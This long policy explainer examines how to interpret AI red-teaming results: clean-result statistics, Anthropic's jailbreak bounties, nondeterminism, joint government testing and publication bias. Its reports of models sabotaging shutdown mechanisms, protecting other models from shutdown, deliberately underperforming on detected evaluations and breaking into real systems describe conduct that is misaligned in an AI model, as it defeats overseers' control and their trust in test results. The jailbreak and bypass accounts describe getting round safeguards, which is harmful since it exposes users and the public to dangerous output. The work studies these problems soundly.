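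Total harm depends on how severe attacks are as well as how often they succeed. In CAISI's hijacking tests, the 57% average success rate covered both sending a harmless email and stealing a user's files. The theft succeeded less often than the average, but CAISI argued that developers should still take it seriously because the consequences would be much worse. A policymaker estimating total harm therefore needs a separate rate for each kind of failure.

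A determined attacker with a single goal, such as a terrorist planning a bombing, cares how much time, money, skill and risk of exposure one success would take, and how that compares with other options. The rate per response hardly matters to them. A result such as "an expert needed 7 hours and a new method" is therefore much more useful for judging this threat than "0.9% of responses". It still doesn't show how many attacks to expect, because that depends on how many people would be willing to make the effort and take the risk, which no red-team exercise measures.

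Measures of how much effort an attack takes are also the right evidence for deciding whether safeguards give society more time. AISI expects dangerous capabilities to become cheaper to develop and harder to contain, but argues that strong defences on the leading systems can delay easy, widespread misuse. Governments could use the delay to prepare. Even if every system eventually breaks, whether that policy is working depends on whether attacks are taking more effort or less.

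Some decisions need both kinds of evidence. A criminal who plants hidden instructions on thousands of web pages makes money from every agent that obeys them, so a safeguard that cuts the success rate from 50% to 5% removes nine tenths of the income and may make the scheme unprofitable. That reduction is a gain for a regulator concerned with fraud. But a regulator concerned with a single catastrophic attack may find a 5% success rate little better than no safeguard if attackers can retry without limit.

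## What does a test that finds nothing prove?

A test that finds no failures puts an upper limit on how often the system fails in similar conditions, but it cannot show that the system never fails. Statisticians estimate this limit with the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

The rule comes from asking which failure rates would make a clean result unlikely. A system that fails each trial with probability p passes all n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a clean result on it puts the failure rate below 0.57%, or about one in 174. A clean result on 2,100 prompts puts it below 0.14%.

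Medicine has long used the same reasoning for side effects that nobody has seen yet. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the classic warning that observing no events does not mean the risk is zero.

When a test finds no failures, the upper limit it sets on the failure rate can still be well above the rate that matters. A model that fails once in 1,000 trials passes a 520-prompt test 59% of the time, because 0.999⁵²⁰ is about 0.59. A tester needs at least 2,995 prompts to bring that model's chance of passing below 5%. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

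### How much a clean result should change a belief

A policymaker may want to know whether a clean result is better evidence that a system is acceptably safe than that it isn't. Kaur, a company researcher at APIsec Research Labs, answers this with likelihood ratios. In the main example, a system with elevated risk fails 0.1% of the time and an acceptable one fails 0.05% of the time. Kaur halved the rate because safety reports claim that improvement most often.

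For 520 clean trials, the likelihood ratio is (0.999 ÷ 0.9995)⁵²⁰, or about 0.77. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely before the test should lower the probability of elevated risk from 50% to about 44%. If the two failure rates were 1% and 0.5% instead of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio would be 0.07 and the probability would fall to about 7%. A system that fails 1% of the time would average about five failures in 520 trials, so seeing none would be surprising, whereas a system that fails 0.1% of the time would average only about half a failure.

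Kaur calls these assumed failure rates "defensible rather than authoritative". For rare failures, setting the acceptable rate at half the elevated rate has little effect on the result. Even if an acceptable system never failed and an elevated-risk system failed 0.1% of the time, 520 clean trials would have a likelihood ratio of 0.59, which would lower the probability of elevated risk from 50% to only 37%.

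The table shows how quickly the required number of trials grows as failures become rarer. In each row, an acceptable system fails half as often as one with elevated risk.

| Failure rate if risk is elevated | Chance of passing 520 trials | Clean trials needed to halve the odds of elevated risk | Clean trials needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 138 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 1,386 | 4,602 |
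| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 138,629 | 460,514 |

For any limit on the number of trials, there is therefore a failure rate below which a clean result can't provide the evidence a regulator wants. Kaur assumes that a tester can run at most 100,000 independent trials. If a clean result only has to halve the odds, the boundary is about 1.4 failures in 100,000 trials. If it has to reduce the odds a hundredfold, which may be sensible when a mistake would be catastrophic, the boundary rises to about 9 in 100,000. For failure rates below the boundary, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

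The budget of 100,000 is debatable, since Anthropic has reported exercises with several hundred thousand queries. But those queries were far from independent, and the calculation requires independent trials. Kaur also does not claim that the rates of help with biological or chemical weapons fall below the boundary, because nobody has measured them well.

A tester can sometimes get around the problem by counting milder failures, such as partly harmful answers. These happen more often than serious failures, so finding none is more informative. The tester then has to show that a system with few mild failures also has few serious ones.

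### When one failure favours the safer hypothesis

A single failure in 520 trials can be evidence that a system is safer. Suppose again that the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%. The tester should expect an average of 5.2 failures at the higher rate and 2.6 at the lower. The probability of exactly one failure is 2.8% at the higher rate and 19% at the lower, so this result is almost seven times as likely if the system is the safer one.

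If the failure rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, a clean result is 1.3 times as probable at the lower rate. One failure is more than the tester should expect at either rate, but it is 1.54 times as probable at the higher rate, so in this case it is stronger evidence than a clean result.

Kaur calculates when one failure and a clean result have equal weight as evidence. For 520 trials, they do when the higher failure rate is 0.133% and the lower one is half that. One failure then raises the odds of elevated risk by a factor of about 1.4, and a clean result lowers them by the same factor. With 100,000 trials, the higher rate at which the two results have equal weight falls to about 0.0007%.

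Kaur describes the clean result as "outweighing" a single failure when failures are more common than this, but the word is accurate only when the higher rate is between 0.133% and about 0.27%. Above that range, one failure in 520 also favours the safer hypothesis, so the two results no longer conflict.

### Near-duplicate prompts and long tasks

Test writers often produce many prompts by filling in one template or paraphrasing one request. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so 520 such prompts may provide much less information than 520 independent trials.

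Kaur corrects for this with the design effect, a standard tool in survey statistics:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family of near-duplicates, and ρ measures how similar results are within a family, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the approximate number of independent trials. With families of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent trials. If the test finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is then about 2% instead of 0.57%. If the results within each family were identical, there would be only about 21 independent trials and the limit would be 13%. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation and recommends statistical models that represent the correlation directly.

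Sampling several answers to one prompt creates the same problem. For Claude 2, Anthropic collected five answers to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all. One of the prompts that led to bad answers did so about half the time, which suggests that answers to the same prompt tend to fail together. Kaur reviewed nine safety disclosures from AI developers and found that none reported how strongly the results were correlated.

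Even a varied test puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for prompts like the ones in it. When Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Most of those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

Tests of AI agents raise a further difficulty because a dangerous task may have several stages. An agent would rarely get through the whole task, so testers often start it at each stage separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what such a test shows about an agent that can keep trying. In the paper's example, an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four stages. The question is how many attempts it could then make in real use with 97.5% confidence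 that its chance of finishing the task stays at or below 1%.

The answer depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. If each failure sends it back to the beginning, the 40 clean trials cover up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a stage as one attempt. If it keeps its progress, they cover only 10. The clean trials are compatible with a success rate of about 9% at every stage. At that rate, the agent has less than a 0.01% chance of four successes in a row (0.09⁴), but a much higher chance of four successes spread over a dozen attempts. An agent that can save its work therefore needs far more testing than one that has to start again. The calculation also assumes that the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than from the testers' prepared starting points, an assumption the test doesn't check.

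### Checking that the test can find the flaw

A failed attack is evidence of safety only if the attack is more likely to succeed against an unsafe system than against a safe one. Kaur illustrates this with invented rates. If a campaign defeats 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11. If individual prompts instead produced unsafe output 0.1% of the time in unsafe systems and 0.05% of the time in safe ones, about 4,400 prompts in a row without unsafe output would be equally strong evidence.

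The result of a campaign that defeats safe and unsafe systems equally often is no evidence of whether a system is safe. If a campaign defeats 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones, even five failures to defeat a system are slightly weaker evidence of safety than one failure of the campaign that separates safe and unsafe systems well.

An attack that almost never works is just as uninformative when it fails. The prewritten prompts in GAO's test, for example, missed a weakness that all four chatbots had.

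Testers can detect this problem in advance by running the same procedure on a positive control, a system known to have the flaw, and recording how often they find it. If they find the flaw in nine of ten runs, a clean result on another system can have a likelihood ratio as low as 0.1. If they find it in only two of ten, the ratio can't be much below 0.8, however carefully they ran the test. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build suitable control models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. A full calculation also requires the success rate against an acceptably safe system, which is harder to measure because testers first need to know a system is safe.

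A positive control can mislead if the model under test recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than usual. Kaur cites research showing that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. If the control does not change its behaviour in this way, it makes the test look more sensitive than it is.

Running more trials can't eliminate the chance that an unsafe model recognises the test and hides its behaviour. Suppose such a model has a 50% chance of recognising a test, and behaves perfectly throughout if it does. It then has at least a 50% chance of a clean result, whether the test has 100 prompts or a million. A clean result is therefore at least half as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one, so it can at most halve the odds that the model is unsafe.

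### Anthropic's jailbreak challenges

In early 2025, Anthropic published a clean result and then invited the public to try to disprove it. The company was testing constitutional classifiers, AI models that monitor a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block harmful material. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first challenge. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part over two months. Anthropic's headline figure was more than 3,000 hours of work. The researchers' central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

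The participants submitted 113 reports, and none of them answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But nine reports answered more than six questions at that level of detail, so the test found nothing only under a demanding definition of success. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed by the focus on universal jailbreaks, since a partial one would also reveal a worrying gap (Willison, 2025). Sharma and colleagues argue that universal jailbreaks matter most because a novice needs reliable help with nearly every step of a complex process. That is a good reason to measure universal jailbreaks separately, but it doesn't justify treating partial ones as harmless.

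One report appeared to succeed, but the researchers traced it to a software error that let a little more text through after a classifier had flagged the answer. They did not count it against the classifiers, which makes sense for judging the classifiers alone, but someone using a product with the same error would still receive the text.

The prototype was also impractical because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A chatbot that refuses everything would pass any jailbreak test, so a clean result needs to come with a measure of wrongful refusals.

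The researchers ran something close to a positive control by testing a random 10% of the challenge queries on a model without safety training. Only about 16% succeeded, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards. Most of the queries would therefore have failed against almost any model, so their number exaggerates how severe the test was. Ordinary safety training reduced the success rate only to about 14%, but with both classifiers in place it fell to 0.5%. This comparison is better evidence for the classifiers than the raw count of failed queries.

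From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to get a public demonstration to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part, spending about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody succeeded on all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had found a borderline one.

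The later success is consistent with the earlier clean result. If each participant counts as one trial, 0 successes among 183 people puts the success rate below about 1.6%. One universal jailbreak among 339 people is a rate of 0.3%. At that rate, a group of 183 would find nothing about 58% of the time, so the first result could easily have been clean even if both systems were equally strong.

The exercises also differed in their questions and grading. In the demonstration, an automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would not get this feedback and that, in real use, the company could fix weaknesses as it noticed them, whereas it left the demonstration unchanged. However, the grader refused to assess about 1% of submissions, and such refusals can make a system look safer than it is.

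### How later versions fared

Anthropic continued testing with a program that offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results for classifiers on that model and for three later designs. In that paper, a jailbreak is high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model, and universal only if it gets all eight answered at that level.

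| Version | Queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on inputs and outputs | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Bounty testers found no universal jailbreaks in the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty result alone looks like strong evidence of improvement. If universal jailbreaks had been as common per query as in the first row, testers should have found about three, and there was only a 4% chance of finding none. But the bounty had not included the attackers who could succeed, despite the large number of queries.

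The clean result for the production version is weaker evidence, because testers made fewer attempts. At the rate in the first row, they would have found about one universal jailbreak on average, and they had a 32% chance of finding none even without any improvement. These percentages are also calculated as if the queries were independent, which makes both clean results look more informative than they are. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* nevertheless presents the absence of a universal jailbreak as a crucial finding.

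Anthropic made the same claim about Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, saying that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had tested its new models for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Quartz (2026). SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that, shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak.

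Amazon researchers also bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, which it lifted on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classed the bypass as minor because weaker models could produce the same results. It added that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but that making any model fully robust is "probably impossible". The bypass did not contradict the finding of no universal jailbreak, but that finding was of little use in judging how serious the bypass was.

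Anthropic has since proposed grading jailbreaks by severity, based partly on how much they add to what existing tools can do. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". How reassuring that is depends on what lesser jailbreaks testers found and how the company graded them.

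## Can someone else get the same result?

People who ask whether a red-team result is reproducible may mean any of three things:

- **Repeatability:** do the same inputs give the same result on the same model?
- **Replication:** does another team that follows the same protocol reach the same finding?
- **Currency:** does the finding hold for the version now on sale?

A result can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, GAO's record of its spring 2026 test could be sound even if none of its prompts still worked. Which check matters depends on what a policymaker wants to do with the result.

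| Policy use | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Holding a hearing | A trustworthy record that the failure happened. The failure doesn't have to recur, but a claim about its cause needs replication. |
| Writing a general rule | Replication, preferably on several systems. |
| Approving or buying a product | Currency, because customers will use the present version. |
| Penalising a company for a past failure | Repeatability on the version sold at the time, or a complete record of the original run. |

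### Why one prompt gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should always get the same answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that in practice it often doesn't. The company sent one large open model 1,000 identical requests and got 80 different outputs, according to *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the computer adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds that the number and type of processors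 also matter, and that a tiny early difference can lead a long chain of reasoning to a different conclusion.

Some of this variation changes whether a model refuses. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful requests, each under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (a number that fixes the random choices). A judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got more than one label. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% did, partly because the judge was inconsistent. Most of the unstable cases were borderline. For 89% of requests for copyrighted text, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers got the same label, whereas none of the 15 requests about self-harm varied that much. These were plain requests to small models, so the percentages may not apply to jailbreaks of leading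 chatbots.

Suppose a company hears of a jailbreak, reruns the prompt and gets a refusal. If the prompt works 5% of the time, ten reruns will all fail about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The company would need 59 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A few failed reruns are therefore weak evidence that the original success never happened, although they suggest that the prompt is unreliable.

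### When governments ran the same tests

In late 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same school mathematics problems. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the three scores differed by more than five percentage points. The result should have been easy to replicate, because the test measured ability rather than resistance to attack and every problem had one right answer. The institutes shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to how the software picked out the final answer and how much text the model could write. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

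The institutes looked for mistakes because their scores differed. If all three had made the same mistake, their scores would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to look.

On a reading test, the model scored 82.7% when the American team ran it, 77.5% for the Singaporean team and 73.3% for the British team. The scores differed because the American team had spent more time refining its instructions to the model. Skill and effort matter even more in red teaming, where testers have to invent their inputs. For example, outside experts found universal jailbreaks in a version of Anthropic's classifiers that had withstood a public bounty programme. If a second team can't reproduce a jailbreak, a policymaker should ask whether that team has ever found a comparable one.

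The network's second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on hacking exercises, with shared settings and ten attempts per task. On a set of 79 tasks, one model had mixed results on 39 and the other on 45, solving them on some attempts but not on others. A team that made only one attempt per task could therefore have recorded either a success or a failure on about half of them.

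The test environment also had faults. A keyword search found signs of them in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task, the instructions named a file that didn't exist, which spoiled four of ten attempts. Another team using the same software would get the same wrong result, so agreement between teams doesn't show that a test is correct.

Scoring also caused disagreement. In the part of the exercise on fraud and data leaks, AI judges disagreed with human judges on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. Human judges sometimes disagreed with each other too, for instance about whether sending a patient's details to a doctor is a leak.

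Even the results can be misreported. Seah and colleagues found that high temperatures hurt "Model E" and left "Model F" largely unaffected, but UK AISI's web summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reverses the two models. The data in the full report support Seah and colleagues' version, since Model E's scores fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. Model F also ran with two extra settings that limit randomness, which may be why temperature affected it less. To repeat the Model F test, another team would need those settings as well as the published temperature.

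### Rebuilding published attacks

Replications of jailbreaks have been mixed but fairly reassuring. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild 30 published attacks, 22 with help from the original code and eight from the papers alone. They matched the original models, settings and judges as closely as they could. On average, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 0.26 percentage points more often than the originals.

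That average conceals larger gaps because results above and below the published rates cancel out. Individual results ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it, and the typical gap was 5.7 points in either direction. The researchers also gave an extra round of repairs to attacks that fell more than ten points short, but not to attacks that overshot by as much. This makes failures to replicate look rarer than they would if both groups had been treated the same way. The study is still good evidence that most of these attacks work roughly as their inventors reported.

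Two judges can also arrive at the same success rate while disagreeing about which answers were harmful, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out. The paper recommends recording the judge's version and prompts, the rules for selecting attempts, and how much the results vary when testers repeat the whole test. If that information is missing, it advises treating a difference between results as a description of those runs only.

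### The shutdown experiments

Repeating a test sometimes confirms the result but changes the explanation for it. In July 2025, researchers at the nonprofit Palisade Research gave AI models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer would shut down. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Three OpenAI models sometimes sabotaged it even when told to allow the shutdown.

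The result soon reached politicians. Palisade Research writes in *Help keep AI under human control* that it briefed dozens of policymakers, including members of Congress, and that the shutdown work served as a "compelling, concrete example of the control problem".

Had the models tried to survive, or only to finish the maths? A Google DeepMind team rebuilt the experiment from Palisade's transcripts and varied the instructions. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives these results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version:

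| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and you must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. DeepMind concluded that the models had resisted because their instructions conflicted and it was unclear which took priority. In many of the runs where Gemini failed to comply, its written reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

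Palisade counted only successful sabotage, whereas DeepMind counted anything other than immediate compliance, including looking through the computer's files. This probably explains in part why Palisade reported that Gemini always complied once told to allow shutdown, while DeepMind reported 84% compliance.

Palisade had already tried clearer instructions, which reduced the sabotage but didn't end it. OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs after the researchers told it to allow shutdown even if the task was unfinished. DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its own setup and found them less effective than the prompts it had written, so the exact wording explains at least some of the disagreement.

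Palisade's researchers have since replied that they never attributed the behaviour to an overall drive to survive, and that they also think the models were mainly trying to complete the task. They say that some of the models they tested still resisted when given DeepMind's key phrase, and that harder maths problems made almost no difference. Their original post had treated survival as one hypothesis. Models resisted more when told they would never run again, but the researchers cautioned that the models had probably recognised the scenario as fictional.

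A participant in a one-week research programme then checked both results with Palisade's public code. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* reports that o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000 runs. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time, so the two figures are roughly compatible. With DeepMind's wording, o4-mini never resisted in 100 runs, though by the rule of three the true rate could still be up to 3%.

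The finding that models sometimes disable a shutdown mechanism therefore held up, and a legislator can cite the experiments for it. However, the experiments are poor evidence that models want to stay alive.

People who commented on DeepMind's analysis disputed how reassuring it is. One argued that a model that treats shutdown as an obstacle to its task is already reasoning dangerously, because being switched off would obstruct almost any task and developers can't write an exception for every harmful shortcut. One of the researchers replied that the danger is much easier to manage if a model reliably obeys a general instruction about priorities. The experiments don't show whether a model would do so, because they tested an instruction about one specific behaviour.

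Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a DeepMind team almost eliminated self-preserving sabotage by removing language that stressed the model's goal. Such language may not explain the results of other experiments. A team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz saw models protect other models from shutdown, and one of its members, Song, said their prompts had contained no such language.

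### The version and the route

A finding from one way of accessing a model may not hold for another. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on questions about how to vote. NPR reported in November, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, that 14% of all the chatbots' answers in October were wrong or outdated, as were about a third of Claude's. This was ordinary testing rather than an attack, since nobody was trying to defeat a safeguard.

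Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web version. If so, voters using the web version would see similar problems, though the exact error rate could still differ. Error counts for each version, using the same questions on the same dates, would show whether it does.

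*AI doesn't have all the answers* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) describes a test in which experts rated half of the models' election answers as inaccurate. The testers used developer interfaces and acknowledged that these don't always give the same answers as the websites. Hsu reported in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that two people using the same website may also get different answers, although the researchers studying this said it was too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias.

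The difference between routes can be large. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in Anthropic's safeguards that affected exchanges with contractors. Testers using the public website could not have found it, however many prompts they tried.

Developers can also update a model, its filters or its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation) without changing the product's name or telling anyone. A tester who reruns an old jailbreak and gets a refusal then can't tell whether the developer has fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked that input. To check whether a finding still holds, testers therefore need to try new attacks as well as the old ones. They also need a dated record of the version originally tested, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the second test contradicts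 the first or was run on a different version.

### Publishing enough without publishing the attack

Palisade could release its transcripts and code because maths problems and a shutdown script are of no use to a criminal. Outsiders could then easily check the work, and one reader rewrote the instructions and got o3 to allow shutdown in 100 of 100 runs. The findings that most worry governments are often the hardest for outsiders to check, because a tester who has got a chatbot to explain how to build a bomb can't be as open. GAO withheld its prompts for this reason.

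Publishing a working jailbreak can also make it less useful as evidence. The developer will probably block it, and the same prompt will then fail in later tests even if a slightly different one would succeed.

However, much of the information another team needs to repeat a test is harmless to publish. A tester can publish the model version, dates, access route, number of campaigns, time limit, stopping rule and judging criteria without revealing any prompts. They can also publish a cryptographic hash of the withheld files, which is a short code calculated from their contents. Anyone who later gets access to the files can recalculate the code and confirm that nobody has altered them since the hash was published.

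With this information, a second team can follow the method using its own prompts. If it succeeds, it has confirmed that the system has that kind of weakness. If it fails, the reason might be different prompts, less skill, an updated product or a mistake in the original test. Someone with access to the original material would have to find out which.

### Logs, frozen versions and confidential repeats

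With full logs, an outsider can check a result without rerunning the test. They can see, for example, whether the judge mistook a refusal for a success. Preparing logs for an outsider can also expose gaps in a company's own checks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes hacking tests in which Claude models broke into real systems because a misconfigured environment had given the models internet access. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It found a fourth only because, while assembling records for METR, a nonprofit evaluator, it discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other incidents of similar severity.

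Logs can't show how often a failure would recur, so the tester needs access to the same version of the system. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, so these models are convenient for replication studies. With a closed product, the developer would have to preserve the filters, system prompt and sampling settings as well as the weights. This costs money and means guarding an old version with known weaknesses. It is most worthwhile where a regulator may later have to judge whether a company broke a rule, because testing the current product can't show how the earlier version behaved. Even on a frozen version, the regulator should compare failure rates over many runs, since the exact text will vary.

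A government body could combine these remedies by repeating a dangerous test confidentially and publishing only the method, counts and verdict. For GAO's test, the body could run the withheld prompts on the spring versions, if the companies still have them, and start new campaigns against the current products. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute have some of the skills and access needed, but developers give CAISI their models voluntarily and could refuse a repeat that might embarrass them.

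The repeating team should record its own result before it sees the original team's logs, so that it doesn't copy a mistake. Afterwards the teams should compare logs, as the three institutes did in 2024, because nobody can tell from two conflicting numbers which team went wrong. The body should also commit in advance to publishing failed repeats.

The public would still have to trust a test it couldn't inspect, run by a government that may have a stake in the answer, as with CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek. The result would be more convincing if another country's institute repeated the test. The international network has shown that institutes can share code and logs, but its joint exercises have mostly used public tests, which are much easier to share than a working method for getting bomb instructions from a model.

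## Which attacks get reported, and which do not?

A repeatable result can still mislead a policymaker who never hears about the tests that turned out differently. Before a finding reaches a policymaker, someone has to permit the test, choose a behaviour to look for, decide when to stop, publish the outcome and draw attention to it. If successful attacks are either more or less likely than failed ones to get through these stages, the public record misrepresents how often attacks succeed.

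### How publication changes the apparent rate

Suppose testers run 100 campaigns against a chatbot and 5 succeed. They publish 80% of the successful campaigns and 5% of the failed ones. On average, the public sees 5 × 0.8 = 4 successes and 95 × 0.05 = 4.75 failures. Successes therefore make up 4 ÷ 8.75, or about 46%, of the published campaigns, although only 5% of all the campaigns succeeded.

If p is the true success rate, a is the chance that testers publish a success and b is the chance that they publish a failed attempt, then:

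published success rate = pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b)

The distortion is easier to undo with odds, the number of successes for each failed attempt. Selective publication multiplies the true odds by a ÷ b, which is 16 in this example, so odds of 5 to 95 become 80 to 95. A reader who knows that ratio can divide the published odds by it to get the true odds, and from those the true rate.

| How many times likelier testers are to publish a success than a failed attempt | True success rate behind a published 46% |
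|---|---|
| 1 | 46% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 8 | 10% |
| 16 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.8% |

Readers rarely know the ratio, and the total number of campaigns is a poor substitute. If testers ran 100 campaigns and published 4 successes and 5 failures, the other 91 could have gone either way, so the true success rate could be anything from 4% to 95%. If the reader also knows that the testers published every success, then the other 91 all failed and the rate is 4%.

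Later stages multiply the ratio of successes to failed attempts again. If reporters are four times as likely to cover a published success as a published failed attempt, successes make up 77% of the news coverage. If legislative staff are then twice as likely to pass on a story about a success, successes make up 87% of the stories they pass on. A developer that published 5% of successes and 80% of failed attempts would report a success rate of 0.3% for the same product.

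When many people are attempting attacks, a single published success is weak evidence of how often attacks succeed. Suppose testers run 1,000 campaigns and publish 80% of their successes. The public is almost certain to see at least one success if 1% of campaigns succeed, and has a 55% chance of seeing one if only 0.1% do. Seeing at least one published success is therefore only about 1.8 times as likely under the higher rate, even though that rate is ten times the lower one.

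### Who may test

Developers of closed models decide who gets more access than an ordinary customer. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. On 3 December a Foreign Office minister told an MP that the UK AI Security Institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Both statements can be true, since the minister did not say that the institute tests every such model, but someone who read only the minister's answer would not learn that a company can decline.

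Outsiders without an agreement have to work within the developer's terms of service, which can forbid what a red team needs to try. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that some researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action if they ran such tests or published the results. Longpre and colleagues argued that companies' own researcher access programmes were a poor substitute because the company picks the participants. They asked developers to promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules (a legal safe harbour) and to protect them from account suspension (a technical safe harbour).

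Later that year the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for this kind of research, reasoning that the obstacles came largely from the companies' terms rather than from copyright law. A safe harbour therefore still depends mainly on the companies, unless legislators require one.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a follow-up by Longpre and other researchers, drew on software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately and gives it time to respond before publishing. It proposed standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a shared centre to pass each report to every developer whose system might have the same flaw.

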